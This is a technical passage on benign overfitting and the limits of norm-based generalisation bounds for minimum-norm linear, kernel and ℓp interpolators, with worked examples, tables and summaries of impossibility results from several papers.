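These conditions control the two quantities in the bound. The weak block acts like a ridge penalty of T, so κ is about T/n and κS is about ST/n. The ratio df₂/n is about the number of strong directions divided by n, plus n divided by the effective rank. The strong directions must be few enough for the interpolator to learn accurately, and the weak ones numerous enough for it to spread the noise thinly over them.

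Suppose that ten strong features of variance 1 carry the whole signal, with S = 10 and σ² = 1 as before. Add n²/10 weak features whose variances are equal and total 10. The formulas give:

| n | Weak features | N | N·tr(Σ)/n | N·T/n | E |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 1,000 | 19 | 3.8 | 1.9 | 1.30 |
| 1,000 | 100,000 | 110 | 2.2 | 1.10 | 1.021 |
| 10,000 | 10 million | 1,010 | 2.02 | 1.010 | 1.002 |

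The squared norm of the coefficients grows more than fiftyfold while the test error falls almost to its minimum of 1. Nearly all of this growth comes from fitting noise with features that vary too little to affect predictions.

The bound with the full trace approaches 2 instead of 1, because the strong features have as much total variance as the weak ones. Koehler and colleagues therefore prove a version with T in place of tr(Σ) and an extra factor that depends on the number of strong directions. That factor can't be ignored when there are many strong directions compared with n. In the problem with 50 strong directions and n = 100, replacing the trace with T and leaving out the factor gives 3.7, below the true test error of 6.2 for the weak signal.

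To prove benign overfitting, they also need to know how long the interpolator is. They do not need its exact length, because the shortest interpolator cannot be longer than any other that we can construct. One such interpolator is β* plus a vector that fits the noise with the weak features alone. When the effective rank is large, the weak features of different training examples are nearly at right angles, and the noise-fitting vector has length about σ√(n/T). So ‖β̂‖ is at most about √S + σ√(n/T), and the bound becomes

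E ≤ (σ + √(ST/n))².

In the example at n = 10,000, this gives 1.21, while the true value is 1.002. The estimate is crude because it adds the lengths of the two vectors as if they pointed the same way, but it still converges to σ².

### Longer interpolators and ridge fits

The norm-ball bound addresses whether low norm is the reason the shortest interpolator predicts well, because it also covers longer interpolators. An analysis of the shortest one alone could not show this. Under the conditions for benign overfitting, the bound limits the test error of any interpolator α times as long as the shortest to about α²σ². At n = 10,000 in the example, an interpolator 10% longer than the shortest can have a test error of about 1.21. The interpolators that reach this value differ from the shortest one almost entirely in the weak features, with a small difference along a strong feature.

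A fit that stops slightly short of interpolation also predicts well. Zhou and colleagues prove that, under the same conditions, every ridge fit longer than β* has a test error close to σ², so the test error barely changes as the penalty shrinks to zero. The two terms of the optimistic rate offset each other as the penalty λ changes. The fit leaves a share λ/(λ + T) of the noise in the training errors, so the first term is σλ/(λ + T). The second term, which comes from the length of the fitted noise, is σT/(λ + T), so the two add up to σ for every λ.

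A simulation of this setting used 600 examples, one strong feature and 12,000 weak features of variance 0.0025, with S = 1 and σ² = 0.5. Once the norm of the fit exceeded that of β*, the test error was roughly constant and the bound stayed close to it, even though the training error and the norm changed greatly. For the interpolator, the formulas give a squared norm of 11.5, a test error of 0.53 and a bound N·T/n of 0.57.

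### Inputs that are not Gaussian

The proofs of Koehler and colleagues and of Zhou and colleagues require Gaussian inputs, with any covariance, and a linear true relationship. The inputs must be Gaussian because the proofs use Gordon's theorem. Koehler and colleagues say that the noise need only have light tails. They expected the norm-ball bound to hold beyond Gaussian inputs but left this open.

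Two papers from the autumn of 2026 prove benign overfitting without Gaussian inputs, for interpolators that minimise the Euclidean norm and many other norms. In *Benign Overfitting for General Norms and Distributions*, Barzilai and Shamir (2026) assume that the features are independent and that the features and the noise have tails no heavier than a Gaussian's. When the weak features have equal variances and the signal lies in a fixed number of strong features, their condition for the Euclidean norm requires n to be much larger than T and much smaller than the number of weak features. This matches the conditions of Bartlett, Long and colleagues, and the example above satisfies it.

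Their proof splits the search for the shortest interpolator into two steps. For any choice of the strong coefficients, the weak features have to fit the residual, and the shortest vector that does so has a length proportional to the length of the residual. The strong coefficients of the shortest interpolator are therefore almost those of least squares, because a smaller residual can be fitted with a shorter vector. With Gaussian inputs, the proportionality follows from symmetry. For other inputs, Barzilai and Shamir use the central limit theorem, by which a sum of many independent terms is close to Gaussian if no single term dominates. The label noise ensures this by spreading the residual fairly evenly over the training examples.

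This argument covers only the shortest interpolator, so it extends the conclusion about benign overfitting but not the bound N·tr(Σ)/n. The rate it guarantees is also slow. One term in its bound on the excess risk is the fourth root of roughly the number of strong features divided by n, plus a logarithmic term. In the example at n = 10,000, this term is about 0.2 before multiplying by an unspecified constant, while the formulas give an excess risk of 0.002.

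*Benign Overfitting Property of the Minimum ℓ_q-norm Interpolant Estimator in Regression Problem* (Adamczak, Lecué and colleagues, 2026) allows heavier tails. For the Euclidean norm, one of its results needs independent features with slightly more than four finite moments and noise with four. The proof keeps a uniform convergence argument for the strong directions, where the norm of the interpolator's coefficients stays small. In the weak directions the norm is large and the coefficients consist mostly of fitted noise, so the proof uses a version of the Dvoretzky–Milman theorem instead. This theorem shows that the norm needed to fit a set of labels with the weak features depends almost entirely on the labels' Euclidean norm, as in Barzilai and Shamir's argument.

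They also stress that benign overfitting requires the signal in the weak directions to contribute a vanishing amount to the label variance. The problem with 5,000 weak directions is far from meeting this requirement when its signal lies in those directions.

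## When do norm-based generalisation bounds fail?

Norm-based bounds fail when they must also cover large-norm coefficient vectors that do not fit the training data, or when they must hold for very different data distributions that lead to the same fitted model. Most of the evidence comes from interpolators of noisy labels, whose norm grows with the amount of data while their test error falls.

### Kernel interpolators

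Kernel regression is linear regression on a very large, often infinite, set of features. A kernel function gives the inner product of any two examples' feature vectors without computing the features themselves. These inner products are the entries of the Gram matrix K, and the squared norm of the interpolator is yᵀK⁻¹y, as before.

Belkin, Ma and Mandal (2018), in *To Understand Deep Learning We Need to Understand Kernel Learning*, fitted such interpolators with a Gaussian kernel, whose value falls off smoothly with the distance between two examples. On a synthetic problem with two well-separated classes and 50 input coordinates, adding 1% label noise raised the norm more than tenfold, yet the test error was still only about 1%. When the classes overlapped so much that even the best classifier makes 15.9% errors, extra noise hardly changed the norm, because the interpolator was already fitting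 a lot of noise. On the digit images of MNIST, the test errors were:

| Training images | Original labels | 10% of labels randomised |
|---|---|---|
| 500 | 9.4% | 21.0% |
| 1,500 | 5.5% | 16.3% |
| 3,000 | 4.1% | 14.0% |
| 7,500 | 2.6% | 13.0% |
| 15,000 | 2.1% | 12.2% |

Randomising 10% of the labels among ten classes changes 9% of them, so no classifier can have a test error far below 9% on labels corrupted this way. With 15,000 images, the interpolator's test error is about three percentage points above that, although it has fitted every wrong label.

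Belkin and colleagues also prove that if the labels are noisy, any function that fits all n of them, a fixed share by a clear margin, has a norm above A·exp(B·n^(1/k)), where k is the number of input coordinates and A and B are positive constants. They prove this by counting how many labellings the functions in a norm ball can fit. With a smooth kernel, this capacity grows only like the k-th power of the logarithm of the ball's radius, but fitting noise requires a capacity proportional to n.

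Most bounds for kernel methods contain a power of the norm divided by a power of n, so they eventually diverge. The theorem matters less at realistic sample sizes, however. With 50 coordinates, n^(1/50) rises only from 1.15 to 1.20 between 1,000 and 10,000 examples, so the theorem predicts steep growth in the norm over that range only if B is large.

A bound can stay accurate as the norm grows. In the example of benign overfitting, the squared norm grew more than fiftyfold while N·T/n approached the test error. But constants matter, as Belkin and colleagues argued. A bound for noisy data must give a value between the noise level and the error of random guessing, and in 2018 they knew of no bound with constants tight enough for that.

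### Bounds that rise while the error falls

Deep networks show the same pattern without added noise. Nagarajan and Kolter (2019), in *Uniform convergence may be unable to explain generalization in deep learning*, trained networks of depth 5 and width 1,024 on MNIST until they classified 99% of the training images correctly by a fixed margin. The test error fell roughly as n^(−0.43). The weights' distance from their starting values grew at least as fast as n^0.4, and the product of the largest singular values of the weight matrices grew in proportion to n. Two published bounds built from these quantities therefore grew at least as fast as n^0.68. Ten times as much data cut the test error by a factor of 2.7 and raised the bounds by a factor of almost 5.

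This happened when training on one image at a time, and the bounds behaved better with larger batches. A better norm might also have repaired them. To rule out such repairs, Nagarajan and Kolter constructed a linear classification problem in which any bound of the usual kind fails.

Each input has a signal part and a noise part. The signal part is 2yu, where y is the label (+1 or −1) and u is a fixed vector of squared length 1/n. The noise part has D independent Gaussian coordinates of variance 32/D, with D much larger than n. One step of gradient descent from zero gives a weight vector equal to the sum of the training inputs, each multiplied by its label.

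On a new input, the signal part of the weights contributes 4y to the output. The noise part contributes a random number with standard deviation 32√(n/D), which is about 1 for n = 100 and D = 100,000. The classifier is therefore wrong on fewer than one in 20,000 new inputs. On a training input, the noise part of the weights contains that input's own noise, which adds about 32y, so the output is about 36y.

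If we reverse the sign of the noise part of every training input and leave the signal and labels alone, the output becomes about 4y − 32y = −28y, and the classifier gets all the reversed examples wrong. But the reversed dataset is exactly as probable as the original, because Gaussian noise is symmetric.

A two-sided uniform convergence bound limits the absolute difference between test error and training error for every predictor in a class and every dataset in a collection of typical ones. If the collection has probability at least 3/4, it must contain many datasets along with their reversed copies. A classifier trained on one of these datasets has almost no test error but misclassifies every point in the reversed copy, so the bound must be at least nearly 1. This is true even if the class contains only the classifiers that the algorithm produces on typical datasets, all of which predict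 well.

The norm doesn't indicate the low test error either. The weight vector has length about 6√n, the inputs have length about 5.7 and the margin is about 36. The usual norm bound is proportional to the product of the two lengths divided by the margin and by √n, which is about 0.94 for every n, although increasing D makes the test error arbitrarily small.

Nagarajan and Kolter found the same effect in a network with 100,000 hidden units, trained to tell apart points on two spheres of radius 1 and 1.1 in 1,000 dimensions. When they moved every training point to the other sphere and switched its label, the network misclassified all of the moved points, even with about 65,000 training points. Yet its error on random new points fell roughly as n^(−1/2), where n is the number of training points.

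### The junk-features model

Zhou, Sutherland and Srebro (2020) brought the question back to regression in *On Uniform Convergence and Low-Norm Interpolation Learning*. In their junk-features model, a fixed number of strong features with variance 1 carry the whole signal. The remaining junk features are unrelated to the labels and have equal variances that sum to T, which may grow with n, but more slowly than n. The earlier example of benign overfitting fits this model, with ten strong features, S = 10, σ² = 1 and T = 10.

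The junk features act like a ridge penalty of T on the strong ones, as the weak features did before, so the minimum-norm interpolator is consistent: its test error approaches σ². Consistency requires many more features than examples, because even an interpolator chosen with full knowledge of Σ and β* has an expected test error of σ²(d − 1)/(d − 1 − n), which is 2 in the running example at n = 250.

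**The whole norm ball.** At n = 10,000 the example's interpolator has a squared norm of about 1,010 and a test error of 1.002. Any norm ball that contains it also contains vectors that differ from β* by a vector of squared length 1,000 along a strong direction. The variance of the training inputs is not exactly 1 in every strong direction, and the smallest is typically about 0.95. A vector that differs from β* by this much in that direction has a training error of about 951 and a test error of about 1,001, a gap of about 50.

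So a bound on the gap over the whole ball must be at least about 50, even though a predictor that ignores the features has a test error of 11. With n = 1,000 the same calculation gives about 16. More data make the bound worse because the squared radius of the ball grows like n/T, while the discrepancy between sample and true variances shrinks only like √(T/n). Zhou and colleagues prove that the largest gap in the ball goes to infinity. Centring the ball on β* does not help.

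Keeping only the typical outputs discards those useless vectors and helps, but a two-sided bound still cannot show consistency. The junk coefficients must exactly reproduce r, the part of the labels that the strong coefficients leave unexplained. If every junk feature changes sign in the training data, the minimum-norm interpolator keeps its strong coefficients and flips the sign of its junk coefficients.

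On the original data, this second interpolator predicts −r where it should predict r. Its errors are therefore 2r, and their mean square is about 4σ² because a few strong coefficients can absorb very little noise. Its test error is close to σ². The two datasets are equally probable, so Nagarajan and Kolter's argument applies and the bound cannot be below about 3σ². In the example at n = 1,000, the mean squared error on the original data is 3.96 and the test error is 1.02, a gap of 2.9.

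A bound of 3 would show that the model has learned something, since the baseline is 11, but not that the test error approaches 1. The result also covers many other interpolators, including those that minimise the sum of absolute coefficients. Negrea, Dziugaite and Roy (2019), in *In Defense of Uniform Convergence*, prove a similar failure for the minimum-norm interpolator with any Gaussian inputs, with a smaller gap of 1.5σ².

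The argument relies on a predictor that does poorly on one particular dataset and well on new data. A one-sided bound only has to exclude predictors that do well in training and badly on new data, and Nagarajan and Kolter, and Zhou and colleagues, acknowledge that their proofs do not rule out such a bound. In fact, if the interpolator is consistent, a one-sided bound always exists, because we can restrict attention to the training sets on which its test error is close to σ². But this requires already knowing the test error that the bound is meant to control. A one-sided bound over the norm ball still fails in the example, because the vector that broke the bound had a test error above its training error.

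**Only the interpolators.** That vector had a training error of about 951, so it is nowhere near fitting the data. Zhou and colleagues therefore keep the norm ball but consider only the vectors in it that have zero training error. Every interpolator is the shortest one plus a vector at right angles to all the training inputs. Let v be the largest variance that new inputs have in any such direction. Then the largest test error among interpolators of length at most B is

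E + v(B² − ‖β̂‖²) + a remainder,

where E is the test error of the shortest interpolator β̂, given the training data. The remainder is between zero and 2√(R·v(B² − ‖β̂‖²)), where R is the excess risk of β̂.

In the junk-features model, v is about T/n, because the training inputs already determine the strong directions. At n = 10,000, v is 0.001, and the limit for interpolators 10% longer than the shortest is again roughly 1.21. As n grows, the worst test error among interpolators at most α times as long as the shortest converges to α²σ². Setting α = 1 proves that the shortest interpolator is consistent. The successful bounds for Gaussian inputs in the previous section extend this idea to other covariances.

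### Replacing the interpolator with a noise-free one

Negrea and co-authors defend uniform convergence in another way. They apply it to a surrogate, a different predictor whose test error is close to that of the interpolator. In regression, their surrogate is the minimum-norm interpolator of the labels without noise, which earlier sections called β_in. The test error of β̂ is then the sum of

- the training error of β_in on the noisy labels, which is about σ²;
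- the increase in test error from the fitted noise η;
- the gap between the test and training errors of β_in.

Uniform convergence is used only to bound the gap between the training and test error of β_in. This works because β_in does not depend on the noise and is never longer than β*. In the junk-features example at n = 10,000, the training error of β_in is about 1 and the fitted noise adds 0.002. The theorem of Negrea and colleagues limits the gap to 0.46 times an unspecified constant. It proves consistency in the limit but is too loose to measure the error at this sample size. The paper's first version assumed slightly weaker conditions on the covariance, but after Alexander Tsigler found an error, Negrea and colleagues adopted the benign-overfitting conditions of Bartlett, Long and co-authors.

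So the result still depends largely on a separate argument about the noise, and with other kinds of data it may be unclear what to remove. For such cases they suggest a surrogate that discards part of the training data. Suppose each input is a string of 100 random bits, and a classifier is right everywhere except at the exact opposites of its training inputs. It almost never errs on new data, but it errs on every example in the dataset made of those opposites, so two-sided uniform convergence fails. If the surrogate redraws 30 bits of each training input at random, their bound on the error with 1,000 examples is about 0.00001.

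### Three quantities in a random-feature model

Yang, Bai and Mei (2021), in *Exact Gap between Generalization Error and Uniform Convergence in Random Feature Models*, calculated how much a uniform bound over a norm ball tightens when it covers only the interpolators in the ball. They studied least squares on random features, with inputs uniform on a sphere and a linear true function. The ball's squared radius was 1.5 times the squared norm of the shortest interpolator. They compared the largest gap between test and training error in the ball, the largest test error among interpolators in the ball, and the test error of the shortest interpolator. In a simulation with 500 features, 300 examples and 200 input coordinates, the first two quantities followed their formulas.

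The table shows the effect of having ten times as much data when n is large and there are many more features than examples. When the labels are noisy, the last three rows refer to the amount above σ².

| | No label noise | Noisy labels |
|---|---|---|
| Squared norm of the shortest interpolator | unchanged | 10 times larger |
| Largest gap in the ball | 3.2 times smaller | 3.2 times larger |
| Largest test error among interpolators in the ball | 10 times smaller | unchanged |
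| Test error of the shortest interpolator | 100 times smaller | 10 times smaller |

The largest gap between training and test error in the ball scales as the squared radius divided by √n. Without noise, the radius stays bounded, so the bound goes to zero, but much more slowly than the true error. With noise, the squared radius grows in proportion to n, so the bound diverges like √n, as it did in the junk-features model.

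With noisy labels, the bound over interpolators remains finite but does not converge to σ², largely because of the factor 1.5. By the formula of Zhou and colleagues, the test error of the worst interpolator in such a ball tends to 1.5σ². With a factor of 1, the only interpolator in the ball is the shortest one, and the bound equals its test error. The guarantee therefore weakens when one knows the norm only roughly.

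Both bounds do better when the number of features grows with n fixed. They approach their limits at the same rate as the true error, so they correctly predict that wider models have lower test error. Yang and colleagues estimated all of these rates from numerical evaluations of their formulas, and the theorem behind the formulas assumes two properties of random matrices that they did not prove.

### Bounds that use only the fitted model and n

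Even where two-sided uniform convergence fails, some other proof might give a good bound. Bartlett and Long (2020), in *Failures of model-dependent generalization bounds for least-norm interpolation*, rule out a class of bounds however they are derived. A bound in this class depends only on the fitted coefficient vector, the number of examples and the confidence level. It must hold for every distribution in which the inputs and labels jointly have tails no heavier than a standard Gaussian's. It must also be bounded-antimonotonic, meaning that it grows by at most a constant factor when the fitted vector stays the same and the sample size at most doubles.

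For every such bound, there are distributions with Gaussian inputs on which the minimum-norm interpolator has excess risk at most a constant times 1/√n with high probability. Yet for most sample sizes n, the bound on that excess risk is above a fixed positive constant with probability at least 1/2.

The proof constructs two problems that produce the same fitted vectors:

1. Start from a case of benign overfitting, with Gaussian inputs and about n² features. One feature has variance 1/81, and the others have tiny equal variances. The noise variance σ² is also 1/81.
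2. Draw 2n inputs from it and keep them as a fixed pool. In the pool problem, every training and test input comes from this pool, with fresh label noise each time.
3. Train on about 1.4n draws from the pool. They contain about n distinct inputs, because some inputs come up repeatedly. No function can fit two different labels at the same input, so least squares fits their average.
4. In the fresh problem, every input is a new Gaussian draw. Its label noise is an average over a random number of draws, with the same distribution as in the pool problem. A sample of about n examples then looks exactly like the distinct pool inputs with their averaged labels.

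The minimum-norm interpolator therefore has the same distribution in both problems, but its test error differs. In the pool problem, about half of the test inputs appeared in training. On those inputs, the interpolator repeats the noise it fitted, which adds about 0.42σ² to the test error. In the fresh problem, test inputs are nearly orthogonal to the training inputs in the weak directions, so the fitted noise has little effect on the test error.

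A bound that depends only on the fitted vector and n cannot distinguish the two cases. It has to be large enough for the pool problem, which makes it too large for the fresh one. The proof needs the condition on how fast the bound can grow because the sample sizes differ, 1.4n against n. The theorem applies to other norms as well as the Euclidean norm, since the bound can use the whole coefficient vector.

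A bound could avoid this by using the training inputs, because the sample from the pool contains repeated inputs and the fresh one never does. It could also assume more about the distribution, as the bound N·T/n does by requiring Gaussian inputs. In the fresh problem, N·T/n gives about 0.83σ², which is correct because averaging reduces the label noise. In the pool problem it gives at most that, while the true test error is about 1.42σ². The bound succeeds on benign overfitting because it doesn't apply to data like the pool.

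### Impossibility beyond linear regression

*Fantastic Generalization Measures are Nowhere to be Found* (Gastpar, Nachum and colleagues, 2023) extends this kind of argument to classification with noise-free labels and to any type of model. It examines whether a rule can estimate the test error from the fitted model and the training set accurately for every learning algorithm and every distribution. Suppose a class of models can produce every possible labelling of some set of D points, and the training set has n ≤ D/2 points. The paper proves that for large D, any rule of this kind is off by at least about 1/8 on roughly half of the combinations of algorithm and distribution it considers.

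A model that fits all n training examples can have very different test errors depending on how it was chosen. If the algorithm always outputs this model whatever the data, and the model is the true labelling, its test error is zero. If the algorithm picked it at random from the many models that fit the data, it is wrong on about half of the unseen points. These make up at least half of all points, so its test error is at least about 1/4. An estimate based only on the model and the training set is the same in both cases, so it must be off by at least about 1/8 in one of them.

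They next let the rule depend on the algorithm as well. The test error is then easy to estimate for an algorithm that always outputs the same model, because its training error is a good estimate. But when there are too few data to learn every distribution, an algorithm that learns some distributions well must fail on others that look the same in training. In one of their examples with 11 classes, the test error is always either 0 or 10/11, and for the algorithms they study no rule gets within 0.45 of it with probability above 0.6, while guessing between the two values at random succeeds with probability 0.5.

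Gastpar and colleagues describe the theorems of Nagarajan and Kolter and of Bartlett and Long as limited to uniform convergence and to linear classifiers. This description is too narrow for Bartlett and Long, whose theorem concerns regression and covers bounds derived in any way. The newer results cover more models and algorithms, but they do not establish how large the error is for minimum-norm regression on typical data. Gastpar and colleagues also acknowledge that researchers disagree about which published bounds the theorems cover and whether a bound needs to be tight everywhere. *Position: Many generalization measures for deep learning are fragile* (2025) continues the criticism of such measures.

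They recommend stating with every bound either the distributions for which it is tight or restrictive assumptions about the algorithm. Generalised cross-validation, which estimated the test error of interpolators accurately in earlier sections, already comes with such conditions.

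## Does it matter which norm is measured?

The choice of norm matters, both for the norm that the training method minimises and for the norm that an observer reports. So far both have been Euclidean. The ℓp norm of a vector is the p-th root of the sum of the p-th powers of its entries' absolute values, so ℓ2 is the Euclidean norm and ℓ1 is the sum of absolute values. The smaller p is, the more strongly minimising the ℓp norm favours sparse vectors, which have few nonzero coefficients.

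Among the coefficient vectors that exactly fit the data point (2, 1) with label 5, (2, 1) has the smallest ℓ2 norm and (2.5, 0) has the smallest ℓ1 norm. Their squared ℓ2 norms are 5 and 6.25, and their ℓ1 norms are 3 and 2.5. By definition, each vector is smaller in the norm used to select it, so this comparison doesn't show which one predicts better.

### The running example under two norms

*Grokking through the Lens of Minimum-Norm Interpolation* (Kur, Rugina and colleagues, 2026) gives equations for the risk of the smallest-ℓp interpolator with isotropic Gaussian features when n and d are large. For p = 1, the interpolator behaves as if each true coefficient had Gaussian noise of variance E/n added to it and then moved towards zero by a fixed amount, stopping if it reached zero. The fixed amount is the one that leaves exactly n nonzero coefficients. For p = 2, each noisy coefficient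 is multiplied by n/d instead of moving by a fixed amount.

Solving these equations for the running example with n = 250 gives the table below. The true coefficients have squared norm 10 in every row, either from ten coefficients of size 1 or spread equally over all 500.

| True coefficients | Norm minimised | Squared length | ℓ1 norm | R |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 nonzero | ℓ2 | 6.0 | 37.7 | 6.0 |
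| 10 nonzero | ℓ1 | 10.2 | 24.0 | 1.7 |
| 500 equal | ℓ2 | 6.0 | 44.6 | 6.0 |
| 500 equal | ℓ1 | 9.1 | 37.3 | 10.4 |

When β* has ten nonzero coefficients, the fit with the smaller ℓ1 norm predicts better than the fit with the smaller ℓ2 norm. The ranking reverses when β* has 500 equal coefficients, and the ℓ1 interpolator then does slightly worse than a predictor that ignores the features. Choosing the norm that ranks the two fits correctly therefore requires already knowing whether β* is sparse.

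### Which norms level off as data grow

The choice of which norm to measure also matters for a single training method as n increases. In *Closed-form ℓr norm scaling with data for overparameterized linear regression*, Zhang and Louis (2025) minimise the ℓp norm of the coefficients for a fixed p between 1 and 2, and derive how the ℓr norm of the solution grows with n for every r from 1 to p.

Their argument starts from the inner product of each feature's column in X with the label vector y. The coefficient of feature j has the same sign as this inner product, and its size is roughly proportional to the inner product's size raised to the power 1/(p − 1). This is exact for a single data point. With p = 1.5 the power is 2, so the data point (2, 1) gives the coefficients (2.22, 0.56), which are in the ratio 4 to 1.

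With many data points, a relevant feature has an inner product of about nβ*ⱼ, because its contributions add up. An irrelevant feature has one of about √(n(S + σ²)) by chance. Zhang and Louis call the first group the spike and the second the bulk. While n is small, the bulk has so many features that it determines the overall scale of the solution, and all the reported norms grow. Beyond some sample size n⋆, the elbow, the spike determines the scale. The coefficients of the relevant features then level off, and each irrelevant one shrinks as n^(−1/(2(p−1))).

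If d grows in proportion to n, there are about n irrelevant features, and their joint ℓr norm scales as

n^(1/r − 1/(2(p−1))).

The exponent is positive when r is below r⋆ = 2(p − 1), so these norms keep growing after the elbow. It is negative when r is above r⋆, so these norms level off, although all of them are computed from the same predictor.

For a single true coefficient of size 1 and little noise, their formula puts the elbow at about (d/n) raised to the power 2(p − 1)/(2 − p), up to a constant:

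| p | r⋆ | Elbow with ten features per example | ℓ1 norm after the elbow |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.1 | 0.2 | about 2 | level |
| 1.5 | 1.0 | 100 | level |
| 1.6 | 1.2 | 1,000 | grows as n^0.17 |
| 1.9 | 1.8 | 10¹⁸ | grows as n^0.44 |

The norms behave differently only if r⋆ is above 1, which requires p above 1.5, and as p approaches 2 the elbow moves out of reach. At p = 1.6 the effect should be visible but mild. With a hundred times as much data, the ℓ1 norm roughly doubles while the ℓ1.5 norm stays constant, so the model appears to become more complex under the first norm but not under the second.

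The experiments support the elbow better than the split. Zhang and Louis kept d at 50,000, set σ to 0.1 and tried p = 1.1, 1.5 and 1.9. With one nonzero coefficient and p = 1.5, the elbow appeared near the predicted n of about 1,400, and with 50 nonzero coefficients it moved to larger n. Of the three values of p, the theory predicts a split only for 1.9, and there the bulk dominated over the whole range. The growing branch also depends on d increasing with n, because with d fixed, the same formula gives a bulk norm that falls after the elbow for every r.

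Another run used p = 1.1 and 5,000 nonzero coefficients. The test error first rose and then fell as data were added, but the ℓ1.1 norm kept rising.

In practice, we may not know which norm training minimises. Zhang and Louis trained diagonal linear networks, in which each coefficient of a linear predictor is a product of trained weights. In these networks, gradient descent favours sparse solutions if the weights start small and behaves like ℓ2 minimisation if they start large. Zhang and Louis matched each starting scale to an effective p, and the reported norms followed the same pattern as for explicit ℓp minimisation. But with noisy labels, a larger learning rate made the ℓ1.1 norm grow for longer and delayed the elbow, and their matching rule does not account for this.

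### Basis pursuit

The interpolator with the smallest ℓ1 norm is called basis pursuit. Without label noise, it recovers a sufficiently sparse β* exactly. With label noise, it also fits the noise, and the thresholding picture gives the resulting increase in test error when d is much larger than n.

Only n of d coefficients survive the threshold, so it lies at about √(2 log(d/n)) standard deviations of the effective noise, which are each about σ/√n if the error is small. A Gaussian tail that far out is close to exponential, and the survivors exceed the threshold by 1/√(2 log(d/n)) standard deviations on average. Adding up n of them gives an ℓ1 norm of σ√(n/(2 log(d/n))). The mean square of an exponential variable is twice the square of its mean, so the squared length of the fitted noise, which is also the excess risk, is

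R ≈ σ²/log(d/n).

Wang, Donhauser and Yang (2021), in *Tight bounds for minimum ℓ1-norm interpolation of noisy data*, prove this for isotropic Gaussian inputs, with an error term smaller than the main term by a factor of order √log(d/n). The number of nonzero true coefficients must be below a constant times n/log(d/n)⁵, and d must lie between about n·log²n and an exponential of n^(1/5). Chinot and colleagues had bounded the prediction error by a constant times σ² and conjectured that it does not go to zero for random noise. The theorem refutes the conjecture, but the excess risk falls very slowly. Halving it requires squaring d/n, for instance by going from 20,000 features to a million with 400 examples.

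In simulations with 400 examples, the error followed the formula for Gaussian, log-normal and random ±1 inputs. The proof uses Gaussian comparison theorems and does not cover the last two. *Minimum Norm Interpolation via The Local Theory of Banach Spaces* (Kur and Pathak, 2026) reaches the same rate with a geometric argument, but for non-Gaussian inputs with light tails its method too would give only a constant.

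Kur and Pathak also show, more precisely, that the squared length of the fitted noise is close to 2/n times the square of its ℓ1 norm. The factor would be 1/n if all n nonzero coefficients had the same size. So when noise accounts for nearly all of the ℓ1 norm, we can estimate R for basis pursuit as R ≈ 2‖β̂‖₁²/n without knowing σ².

The signal makes this rule unreliable because it can increase the ℓ1 norm without changing the excess risk. With n = 400, d = 20,000, σ² = 1 and one nonzero true coefficient of size 1, the equations give an ℓ1 norm of about 8.6, so the rule predicts an excess risk of 0.37, while the actual value is 0.29. If the true coefficient were 100, the excess risk would still be 0.29, but the rule would predict 58.

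The squared length does no better in this example. It is 1.03 for basis pursuit, close to the true value of 1, because shrinking the true coefficient removes almost as much squared length as fitting the noise adds. The ℓ2 interpolator is much shorter, with a squared length of 0.04, but it predicts worse, with an excess risk of 1.0.

Norm-based bounds are also looser here than they were for benign overfitting. The Gaussian width of an ℓ1 ball is its radius times the largest absolute feature value of a random input, which is about √(2 log d). Even with the exact norm, the resulting bound on the excess risk is σ²log(n)/log(d/n), or 1.5 in this example. If d is a fixed power of n, this bound does not go to zero as n grows. The bound is tight only for a vector that puts all its weight on the largest feature, but the fitted noise is spread over about n features.

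Wang, Donhauser and Yang get the right rate by constraining the ℓ1 and ℓ2 norms together. Their argument requires knowing the ℓ1 norm to within a relative error of about 1/log²(d/n). If the estimate of that norm is too large by a constant factor, their error bound is again of order σ², and they leave open whether a better proof could avoid this.

Minimising an ℓp norm with p between 1 and 2 can give much lower test error than minimising the ℓ1 or ℓ2 norm. *Fast Rates for Noisy Interpolation Require Rethinking the Effects of Inductive Bias* (Donhauser, Ruggeri and colleagues, 2022) studies a single nonzero true coefficient with d equal to a power of n. For d = n² and p = 1.1, the excess risk from shrinking the true coefficient falls as n^(−0.7) and the excess risk from fitted noise falls as n^(−1), up to logarithms. For p = 1 the risk falls only as 1/log n, and for p = 2 it does not fall at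 all. A smaller p shrinks the true coefficient less but concentrates the fitted noise on fewer coefficients, where it adds more to the risk.

### Pairing the norm with a second quantity

If no single norm is enough, one can add another term. Hu and Hodgkinson (2026), in *A Regularization-Sharpness Tradeoff for Linear Interpolators*, use the interpolating information criterion, which for the ℓ2 interpolator is

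log‖β̂‖² + (1/n) log det(XXᵀ) − log n,

where det is the determinant. A lower value is better. They call the first term regularization and the rest sharpness, a measure of how strongly small changes in the coefficients affect the fit. The formula comes from Bayesian statistics. Up to constants, it is −2/n times the log of the probability density of the labels under a Gaussian prior on the coefficients, at the prior variance that makes the labels most probable.

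With the second term, the criterion, unlike the norm, does not change when all features are rescaled together. The term also helps when features are irrelevant. Adding 4,500 irrelevant features to the running example at n = 250 lowered the norm but raised the test error. The criterion rises from about 2.18 to 2.38, so choosing the model with the lower value correctly selects the smaller one.

The criterion fails at n = 450, where it is about 2.25 for the 500-feature model and 2.36 for the 5,000-feature model, although their test errors are 11.0 and 10.2. The probability of all the labels is the product of the probabilities of each label given the earlier ones, so the criterion in effect averages over predictions made with fewer examples. The 500-feature model does well on most of those predictions and gets worse only near the interpolation threshold.

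The criterion also cannot distinguish between two signals on the same inputs if their interpolators have equal norms, as in the problems with strong and weak directions.

The second term changes for other norms. When p is 2 or more, adding features typically lowers the regularization term and raises the sharpness term. For ℓ1 both terms fall, which Hu and Hodgkinson suggest may be why sparse methods are popular. For p above 2, the criterion exists only up to a maximum number of features, which is 3n for p = 3.

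Hu and Hodgkinson tested the criterion on random Fourier features of eight datasets. For ℓ2, its rank correlation with test error was at least 0.98 on seven of them and 0.80 on the eighth, a set of facial temperature measurements. But on every dataset the norm term fell with each increase in the number of features, so wherever the test error also fell steadily, the norm alone would have correlated with it just as well. A better test used polynomial features of the temperature data, for which a larger model need not predict better. The criterion followed the test error there too.

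### Exact or approximate fitting

Kur and colleagues ask whether the last step to an exact fit, as a norm penalty shrinks, lowers or raises the test error. They minimise ‖y − Xb‖ plus a multiple of the ℓp norm, for which every sufficiently small penalty gives the interpolator itself, and compare the changes in test and training error as the penalty approaches that point. With isotropic Gaussian inputs and n and d in proportion, they find:

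| Norm minimised | Setting | Effect of the last step on test error |
|---|---|---|
| ℓ2 | noisy labels | rises |
| ℓ1 | noisy labels | rises |
| ℓ1 | no noise, n at the threshold for exact recovery | falls, infinitely faster than training error |
| 1 < p < 2 | sparse β*, n much smaller than d, with or without noise | falls |
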